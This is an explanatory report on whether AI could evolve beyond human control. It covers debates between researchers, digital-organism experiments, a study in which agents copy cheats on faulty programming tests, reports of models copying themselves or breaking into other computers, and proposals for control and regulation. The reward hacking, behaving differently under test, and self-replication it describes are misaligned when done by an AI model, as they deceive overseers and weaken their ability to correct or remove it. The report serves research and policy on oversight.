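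Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls all the copying. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. A developer may select for obedience, while a social media platform selects for whatever keeps users engaged and criminals select for whatever gets past security. Boudry answers that thousands of people with different preferences bred medieval dogs and crops, and that this variety makes it less likely that every lineage will become selfish.

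In the Price equation, selection favours a trait if it raises the number of copies, whether a person chose those copies or a program made them. People can select against manipulation if they notice it and dislike it, but someone who wants an engaging companion may choose a manipulative one without noticing.

Attempts to remove unwanted systems can also favour the ones that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. For example, a clean-up might delete 99% of ordinary copies of a harmful program but only half the copies of a resistant variant. If the variant starts as one copy in 1,000, it makes up about 5% of the survivors after one clean-up and 71% after a second. A clean-up that removes every copy avoids this problem, so it helps to act while there are few copies.

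AI can also inherit acquired traits. Developers can copy whatever a model has learned into its successor, whereas a blacksmith's children aren't born with strong arms. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper, describes several routes, including combining models and passing on small add-on sets of weights. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from other lineages. Inheriting acquired traits could make AI evolution much faster than biological evolution. It could also speed up repairs, because a developer who fixes one model can put the fix into all its successors.

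They add that an evolving system doesn't have to be smarter than people to harm them. The rabies virus has five genes and no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. An AI system that copied itself efficiently could divert computing power or electricity that people needed. The danger could therefore come before AI matches people at every mental task.

### A new major transition?

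The paper's largest claim is that evolvable AI could bring about a major evolutionary transition. Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith developed the idea of major transitions in a 1995 book about the rare events that changed how living things store information or what counts as an individual. In one such transition, single cells that had reproduced separately formed multicellular organisms, which reproduce as wholes.

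Müller and colleagues see early signs of such a transition in AI's growing complexity, its new ways of passing on changes, and teams of agents that work as a unit. But they recognise that people still maintain AI systems and limit how far those systems can evolve. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) objects that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so the trends in AI aren't yet evidence of a major transition. Stronger evidence would be teams of agents that copied themselves and competed as wholes, as multicellular organisms do.

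*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes a different possibility, in which people and AI evolve together. If children inherited copies of what their parents' AI devices had learned, selection could act on the partnership between person and device. That could also be a major transition, but it wouldn't require AI to escape human control.

### The July exchange

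Boudry condensed this criticism into a letter to the journal that published the paper, and Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July 2026. Boudry answered their reply in *What Does AI Want?*, a later essay.

The first disagreement was about caution. Müller and colleagues argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable response is to plan for the worst outcome experts foresee. Boudry objects that giving up a technology can also do great harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. But Boudry is open to an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about principle.

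They also disagree about what testing can achieve. Müller and colleagues say that breeders of complex AI will be able to judge it only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. However, a breeder who misjudges one dog has one dangerous animal, while a developer who misjudges a model may release thousands of copies with the same hidden flaw.

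Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it arises through evolution or training, could give AI systems leverage over people. The systems could then use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry replies that a moth whose wings mimic something else is more likely to survive, whereas a deployed language model gains nothing for itself by deceiving. In Boudry's view, the model only imitates the deceptive people in its training data.

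But deception can help a model get selected. If an unsafe model appears safe in a test, its developers may release it and use it to build the next one. The digital organisms that stopped copying themselves only during tests survived this way, without intending to deceive. And if a model tricks someone into sending it money, that person is harmed even if the model has no interests of its own.

The reply also addressed how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite reports that current AI systems have copied themselves without permission, but agree that this ability did not evolve. Boudry mainly argues that people still set the goals, even for self-modifying systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

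The last dispute was about a comparison in the original paper, which asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 had a long history of evolution in wild animals, while all AI has developed under human control. Müller and colleagues answered that their point was that people knew the routes by which such viruses reach humans and could have regulated those routes better. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. Either way, the comparison can't show how soon AI will evolve on its own.

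Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape human control eventually, but expects an arms race rather than the end of the world. Computer viruses have spread for decades without causing such a disaster, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a fungus that people carried around the world has probably wiped out dozens of amphibian species that had no history of exposure to it. Boudry also mentions that early humans drove many large animals to extinction, but argues that escaped AI would have to compete with AI still under human control.

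### Parasites made of code

Experiments with self-copying programs show that selfishness can evolve without anyone selecting for it. Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and only copied itself. Random errors produced variants, and the system deleted programs when memory filled up.

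Some variants became parasites. One had only 45 instructions and had lost the part that did the copying, so it ran a neighbour's copying instructions instead. It was little more than half as long as its hosts, so it took less time to copy. Hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites appeared that exploited the parasites. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that symbiosis also evolved in Tierra, so selection didn't favour exploitation in every case.

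Parasites could arise in Tierra because programs could read and run one another's code. In Avida, a later system, each program has its own protected memory. Programs copy themselves one instruction at a time, as *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains, and copying errors produce the mutations. Programs that perform certain calculations receive extra processor time.

Avida can have parasites too, but experimenters have to introduce them because ordinary programs there can't evolve into parasites, according to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*. An Avida parasite uses its host's processor time, and can infect only a host that performs at least one of the same calculations. Hosts can therefore escape by evolving the ability to do a calculation that the parasites can't, after which selection favours parasites that can do it as well.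 *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* found that this contest led hosts to evolve more complex abilities than they did without parasites.

The difference between the two systems may matter more for deployed AI than the parasites do. If agents can read and run one another's files, as programs could in Tierra, one agent can exploit another's work or permissions. Keeping agents separate blocks that route, though it may also prevent useful cooperation. Neither system shows how often such exploitation will evolve among AI agents, because the programs were tiny and lived in an environment that rewarded only copying. Most AI agents work on tasks that people set and don't reproduce.

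### Copying from chance

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written self-copying program. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters each. In their programming language, only 10 of the 256 possible characters were instructions. In each round, they joined random pairs of strings, ran each pair as a single program and then separated the two halves. A program could rewrite itself or its partner, and there was no fitness function.

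Stable self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Once a string could overwrite its partner with a copy of itself, its descendants soon filled the population. Most of these programs arose from strings that rewrote themselves and one another, so random mutation wasn't necessary. None appeared in a different programming language, where the shortest self-copying program that people had written was much longer.

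Programs can therefore start to copy themselves without anyone intending it. But 16,000 rounds would amount to about a billion interactions if every string took part in one pair per round, and each interaction could change the code. Large AI models take up many gigabytes and need special hardware, so a working copy won't arise from random edits. The result is more relevant to short texts that agents can rewrite and pass on, such as saved instructions. If a text led agents to copy it into other agents' instructions, it could spread without any model being copied.

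### Agents that learn to cheat from one another

The most direct evidence from current AI concerns behaviour that spreads by imitation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, but agents could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

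In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code. The results below come from several experiments, so small differences between them may not mean much.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the record called accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
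| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The note about the audit was a single added line, so the drop from 96% to 68% in that experiment shows that approval itself encouraged copying. But many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. Vaid suggests that agents also learn a working method from seeing a cheat, even if the reviewer rejected it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. In each network, one agent always cheated, 64 were always honest, and the rest could choose. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Neighbours may have been alike in other ways, so the experiments that changed only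 the record are stronger evidence that agents imitate one another.

These agents ran on released models, so the results apply to deployed AI more directly than those from Tierra. But every task had the same kind of fault, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Models also varied greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

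The results are more limited as evidence of evolution. Agents varied and copied the behaviour they saw succeed, but their weights never changed and cheating didn't give any agent more descendants. Cheating also didn't persist well. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39%, and in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Cheating would be more likely to build up over generations if agents saved it in a lasting memory or developers trained later models on the accepted work.

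### What would change their minds?

Both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as dangerous and support restrictions to prevent it. They also agree that breeding can produce dangerous systems and that people still control most AI reproduction. They disagree mainly about how stable that control is. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

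Boudry and Friederich say they know of no convincing reason to expect commercial AI to become slightly more selfish with each generation while its developers fail to select against it. Evidence of such a trend would count heavily against their position. They would also have to reconsider if programs kept spreading without anyone choosing to copy them, and later versions were better at avoiding removal.

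The claim by Müller and colleagues that selecting for intelligence erodes control would be weakened if stronger models were consistently easier to correct and switch off, including in tests they couldn't recognise as tests. Hendrycks's argument would look weaker if people copied and modified agents freely for years, under strong competition, and traits such as resistance to removal didn't become more common.

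Researchers could begin with public libraries where people share and adapt agents. They could identify agents that are unusually hard to remove, count how often people copy them compared with similar agents, and check how often people edit that trait out. Copying and editing correspond to the two quantities in the Price equation. If the trait became more common despite those edits, Hendrycks's fourth step would have direct support.

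## Can evolving AI be kept under human oversight?

Boudry, who doubts that AI is about to get out of control, wrote in Quillette that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. People who run an evolving system can limit what may change (variation), control and record what descendants inherit (heredity), decide who judges the candidates (selection) and restrict who may copy them (replication). Losing one of these controls doesn't always mean losing the others. For example, developers who can't follow an agent's edits to its own code can still refuse to release the agent.

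### Limits on what may change

The simplest measure is to prevent a system from changing some of its own parts. Gong and colleagues call such limits modification boundaries, and add that the affected parts must not be able to override them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, could rewrite its tools and instructions but not its tests or the rules of its archive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, explains that tests should be off limits because an agent able to edit its own selection rules could delete the checks that made its earlier changes trustworthy.

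Overseers also need to see what happens inside the boundary. *Layered Mutability* (2026) divides a long-running agent into five layers that can change, and argues that self-modification becomes dangerous when it goes deeper than overseers can observe. Its main example is Aineko, an agent that runs continuously, acts on the internet, and can edit the files that describe its character. People can read the edited files, but if an agent retrains its own weights, they mostly have to infer the change from its behaviour.

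A boundary limits where changes happen but does not prevent harmful changes within it. The agents that became less safe after saving lessons from harmless tasks had changed only their memories, which their designers had meant them to change.

### Records of what descendants inherit

If a change turns out badly, people need to know when it entered the lineage and how to undo it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that stores an agent's rules in the same log as its actions, so every self-modification becomes an entry. Suppose an agent that handles refunds rewrites one of its rules and starts overpaying customers. An engineer could replay the run with the old rule, find the first decision that comes out differently, and restore the old rule. The designers haven't yet tried this with an agent that improves itself.

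A log is of little use if the agent can rewrite it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends logs that allow new entries but no changes to old ones. One way to detect changes is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then changes every later code, so anyone who has kept a copy of the latest code elsewhere can detect the change. The survey also recommends labelling each memory with its source. Without labels, an agent may treat a line from a web page as an order from its user.

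Keeping records doesn't ensure that anyone uses them. *Soei* (2026) examined recorded episodes of AI agents writing software. A person was at the end of every episode, yet about one in four episodes that changed code ended without verification. The share could be higher for agents that merge and release code without asking anyone.

Agents may also pass on information through files stored outside them, such as a project guide, a configuration file or a shared prompt that another agent later reads as trusted instructions. Clearing the first agent's memory doesn't remove these files. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore asks developers to record where such files came from and to be able to revoke them, but finds no evidence that existing systems enforce this. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports a similar gap in agents' memory stores, none of which combines limits on what gets in,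 a record of lineage, contents people can read, and repeated testing. Repeated testing matters because an old lesson may have passed its test under conditions that no longer hold.

### Who judges the candidates?

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) examines how evolved systems encounter five safety problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. The running example is a robot that cleans an office.

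| Problem | How an evolved cleaning robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase on its way to a mess |
| Reward hacking | It makes new messes so that it can earn credit for cleaning them |
| Scalable oversight | It hides dirt under a rug because the person scoring it only glances at the room |
| Safe exploration | It breaks vases while learning not to |
| Distributional shift | It behaves badly in an office unlike those it trained in |

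Most evolutionary experiments avoid these problems because researchers build environments where the system can do no harm. A simulated robot in a walled maze can't hurt anyone or damage anything of value, so its success there is weak evidence that the same methods would be safe in an office.

A human judge could notice the broken vase even if nobody had mentioned vases in the fitness function. In interactive evolution, people choose the parents themselves. Picbreeder, a website launched in the 2000s, let visitors breed pictures by picking the ones they liked, and each visitor could continue from someone else's picture. People often find breeding monotonous and get tired, and sharing the work helped with this.

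But a program takes longer to judge than a picture, which a person can assess at a glance. At ten minutes each, reviewing the nearly 6,000 programs from AlphaEvolve's three-week run at Klarna would take about 1,000 hours, which is more than eight people could do working full time throughout the run. Lehman concludes that accurate human judgement is often too expensive to guide the search.

The usual compromise is to train a model to predict people's judgements and ask people about only a few candidates. The search then favours candidates the model overrates, so people should at least check those it rates highest. Gong and colleagues add that whoever proposes a change should not also approve it.

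Safe exploration may always need some human help. A slightly mutated copy of a safe robot controller can be unsafe. To avoid every accident during the search, designers would need an accurate model of the world that recognises catastrophes, examples of every kind of unsafe situation, or a person who steps in. Lehman cites an experiment in which researchers recorded a person's interventions and trained a second model to block actions like those the person had stopped. This saves the person's time, but the second model may miss dangers that never came up while the person was watching.

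### A central place to reproduce

The case for controlling reproduction is clearest for physical robots. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes facilities in Cambridge and Bristol that partly automate robot reproduction. A computer combines or mutates the specifications of successful robots. A 3D printer then makes the offspring's body parts, and robot arms can add stored batteries, motors and processors.

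Researchers have named three risks of robots that evolve. The robots could multiply until they use up space, energy or materials. They could do their task in a harmful way, for instance by cutting up car tyres to get rubber. Or they could become so capable that people let them make the decisions. The first two risks don't require human-level intelligence.

Eiben and colleagues propose allowing robots to reproduce only in one or a few centres. Staff could count the robots, limit how many each centre makes per day, and test each new one before letting it out. They could also inspect a specification and delete it before anything is built from it. If the process went wrong, a "kill switch" would stop reproduction.

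Eiben and colleagues discuss weaknesses in their proposal. Robots might stop sending data about what they do, so each should carry a recorder like those in aircraft. Robots might also find a way to reproduce outside the centre, though the researchers think this very unlikely. As a safeguard, designers could make robots depend on an ingredient that only the centre supplies. They could also build in a lack of interest in reproducing, but later mutations might remove it, so staff would have to check every newborn robot.

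Human feelings could be a bigger problem. People might give extra energy to robots with big eyes or pleasant voices, or leave them switched on, and selection would then favour those features. Users persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o even though it was a chatbot without a body. Some people might also come to see evolving robots as a form of life, and using the kill switch as killing.

Software can reproduce without a factory. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. Of the 32 systems tested, 11 succeeded, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that central human control of AI reproduction be "absolute and complete",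 because anything less will favour systems that can escape it.

### Why imperfect control selects for escape

Suppose an unwanted program has two variants, a common one with 1,000,000 copies and a rare one with 10. In each generation, every surviving program makes 20 copies. Defenders then remove 99% of the common variant's copies but only 90% of the rare variant's, because the rare variant is harder to detect.

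Each common program leaves 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 surviving copies, so the common variant shrinks by 80% per generation. Each rare program leaves 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the rare variant doubles.

| Generation | Common variant | Rare variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 40 |
| 5 | 320 | 320 |
| 6 | 64 | 640 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,240 |

After five generations, the number of programs has fallen from about a million to 640, and anyone tracking only that number would think the defence was working. The number then grows, and nearly all the programs are of the kind the defenders are worse at finding.

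To find out what would be enough, let *b* be the number of copies each survivor makes and *c* the share that defenders remove. Each program then leaves *b*(1 − *c*) surviving copies on average. A variant dies out if that number is below one:

*b*(1 − *c*) < 1, or *c* > 1 − 1/*b*

If each survivor makes 20 copies, defenders must remove more than 95% of each variant's copies to make it die out. Control can be imperfect, but it must pass this threshold for every variant, including any that nobody has noticed. Slowing the copying also helps. If each survivor could make only 8 copies, the rare variant would leave an average of 0.8 survivors and die out, even if defenders still missed 10% of its copies.

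The calculation assumes that *b* and *c* stay constant, that parents don't survive alongside their copies, that no programs arrive from elsewhere, and that the programs never run out of computers. It also assumes that no new variants arise. If new variants can arise, the starting number of programs matters even when control is working. A common variant that starts with a million programs and shrinks by 80% per generation makes about 25 million copies before it dies out. If one copy in 10 million mutates into the harder-to-find form, an average of 2.5 such mutants will appear. If the defenders had started when there were only 1,000 programs, the average would have been 0.0025.

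### What doctors and microbiologists do

Doctors face the same problem with antibiotics, which is one reason people with tuberculosis take several drugs at once. If one bacterium in 100 million resists each of two drugs, and the resistances are independent, only one in 10¹⁶ resists both, and a patient carries far fewer bacteria than that.

Developers could likewise combine several controls, such as limits on network access, limits on computing power and monitoring for unknown programs. But the chances of escaping each control can be multiplied together only if escaping one doesn't help with the others. An agent that stole an administrator's password might get past all three at once.

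Guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health recommend that fewer than one in 100 million engineered microbes survive outside the conditions they were designed for. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so up to 10,000 could still escape. In 2015, researchers at Harvard and Yale improved on this by altering bacteria to need an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. The Harvard team found no escapees among about a trillion cells. Eiben and colleagues' idea of a controlled ingredient for robots works the same way.

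For large AI models, the controlled ingredient could be the special chips they need, though small models can run without them. A numerical escape limit would be harder to apply to AI. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one agent in 100 million escapes, developers would need about 300 million trials without an escape. Biologists can test that many bacteria in a flask, but that many realistic trials with AI agents would be extremely expensive, and the agents, unlike bacteria, might work out that they are being tested.

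### Can anyone measure evolvability?

Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to developers' existing checks, to determine whether an AI system, together with the software around it, has the parts needed to evolve. They give the example of Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run and can also update its model.

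The assessment covers five properties. Testers could already examine most of them, though some only roughly:

| Property | What testers could do today |
|---|---|
| Making copies or starting new instances | Give the agent its own files and an empty machine, and count how often it succeeds |
| Changes that persist | Restart the agent and see which prompts, memories and tools are still there |
| Ways of varying | List everything the agent can rewrite, retrain or merge |
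| Selection pressures | Read the rewards and benchmarks its developers use; estimate the effects of markets and user engagement |
| Access to its surroundings | List its accounts, tools, networks and machines |

Tests for the first property, replication, already exist. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which separately measures the skills a model would need to spread, such as obtaining computing power and copying its weights out of a secure system. Selection is the hardest property to measure. In a laboratory, developers choose the scores used to select agents, but once agents are in public use, nobody has a full record of which ones people copy or why.

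Counting a system's properties is a poor way to judge how dangerous it is. The Darwin Gödel Machine has persistent changes, variation and selection, and the program that runs it makes the copies, but it can do little damage because its environment is isolated. An assistant with access to someone's email and bank account may have fewer of the properties and still do more harm. Assessors would therefore have to consider the properties together.

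Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, added sets of weights, merged models, reward models and settings. Before release, a system would have to meet several conditions. It must be unable to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each version would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would run in a sandbox, a confined environment with limited outside access. An independent system would log risky actions. Developers would have to pass shutdown tests chosen in advance, including some under unfamiliar conditions.

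The short letter calls these conditions thresholds, but most are yes-or-no rules. It doesn't specify how many of the five properties a system must have to trigger controls, or how often a system may fail a shutdown test. Regulators would need those numbers to enforce the conditions.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a more basic obstacle. Revoking a program's signature stops it only on machines that check signatures, and someone running a downloaded model can skip the check. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT because the company ran it, but a developer can't recall weights it has published. No central authority can therefore fully control the copying of open-weight models, and such control is possible for closed models only while nobody steals the weights.

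Cloud companies could still make copying harder by checking who rents large amounts of computing power and shutting down programs that spread without permission. These measures would lower *b* and raise *c* in the calculation above, but they would do less against small models on private computers. Open weights also help oversight by letting independent researchers examine and retrain the models. Much of the research on forgetting under evolution strategies used open models for this reason.

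### What laws and company policies cover

The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks of general-purpose AI. The binding articles are more general, requiring developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is better suited to large models than to self-evolving agents, which could run on much smaller models and get their ability to evolve from the surrounding software.

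The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, also cover systems that keep learning after sale. Changes the provider has planned and described in advance don't require a new assessment, but other substantial changes do. This works for a system with a limited range of changes, but is poorly suited to an agent designed to invent changes its designers haven't thought of. Rana and Singh criticize the Act and the US government's voluntary risk framework more broadly. They consider both necessary, but say neither is enough by itself to detect when a fixed AI system has become a population that persists, changes and undergoes selection.

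Company policies deal more directly with self-improvement than with self-replication. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for AI that improves AI. One is reached when models let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework lists autonomous replication only as a subject for research, without thresholds. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its early threshold for autonomous replication with a more general check on autonomy and added thresholds for AI research. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has thresholds for automating AI research.

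These policies mainly cover what a single model can do. A company could follow them and still lose track of a lineage of agents in which no single version crosses a threshold.

### A wait before the next generation

The newest proposal concerns the time between generations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says this hasn't happened yet. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

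That month, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the development of the most advanced AI. The speed limits would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

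Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The main technical objection to a waiting period is that it would slow research very little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait before using each new AI system delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous system during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

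For example, if the old model makes research twice as fast as people working alone and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast, a company that waits 60 days to use the new one does 120 days' worth of work in that time instead of 132. It could then make up the missing 12 days' worth in about five and a half days with the new model.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14 days inadequate and compares them to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international agreement.

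Others object to Anthropic's role. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, particularly when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's proposal for legislation partly answers this objection, but the 14-day wait is voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to stay ahead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, it also pushes them to race.

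The wait looks like a weak way to slow AI down. It is more useful as time for testing, because a flaw found in those weeks would not yet have influenced the next model. This works only if the tests can find the flaw in the time allowed and someone has the power to extend the wait. A flaw that the previous model shares would still reach the next model, because the previous model keeps working on its successors during the wait.

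### Proposals for a ban

In September 2026, US Representative Ro Khanna announced the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary.

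The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote before the November elections that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, the magazine Reason reported that Casar had since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

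The effect of such a ban would depend on how it defined self-improvement. A broad definition could prohibit ordinary engineering. For example, AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the Gemini models that write its mutations, while people decided whether to use the result. A ban using Anthropic's narrower definition would not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code but can't train a new model, or agents that change only their memories. Lawmakers could instead regulate combinations of abilities, such as a system's ability to modify itself and obtain computing power without permission. That would be closer to Rana and Singh's assessment, and inspectors could check for these combinations before release.

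### How far can oversight reach?

People can already oversee a bounded search. When AlphaEvolve improves a rule for assigning jobs to computers, engineers choose which parts of the rule can change, write the test, keep every version and decide whether to use the best-scoring version. The program can't copy itself or obtain more computing power. Engineers may still approve a rule with a hidden fault, especially if the rule is long, but they can remove it from the machines where they installed it.

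Keeping a self-evolving agent under control in a sandbox also looks feasible, but under stricter conditions. The tests and the power to approve changes must stay outside the agent's reach, and the developers should limit the number of copies and compare each version with both its parent and the original. They also have to watch what leaves the sandbox, because copying an evolved tool or a saved lesson into a product releases part of the agent. No long experiment has yet shown that an agent remains safe through hundreds of changes to itself.

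Complete control is not realistic for agents that can change themselves, obtain computing power and make copies on machines nobody supervises. Defenders could still find and delete many of them, and might keep their numbers low for years. But they couldn't confirm that every variant was being deleted faster than it copied itself, because new variants would keep appearing. The most reliable time to act is before release, when developers can still withhold the ability to copy or the access that copying requires. For open-weight models, that means before developers publish the weights.
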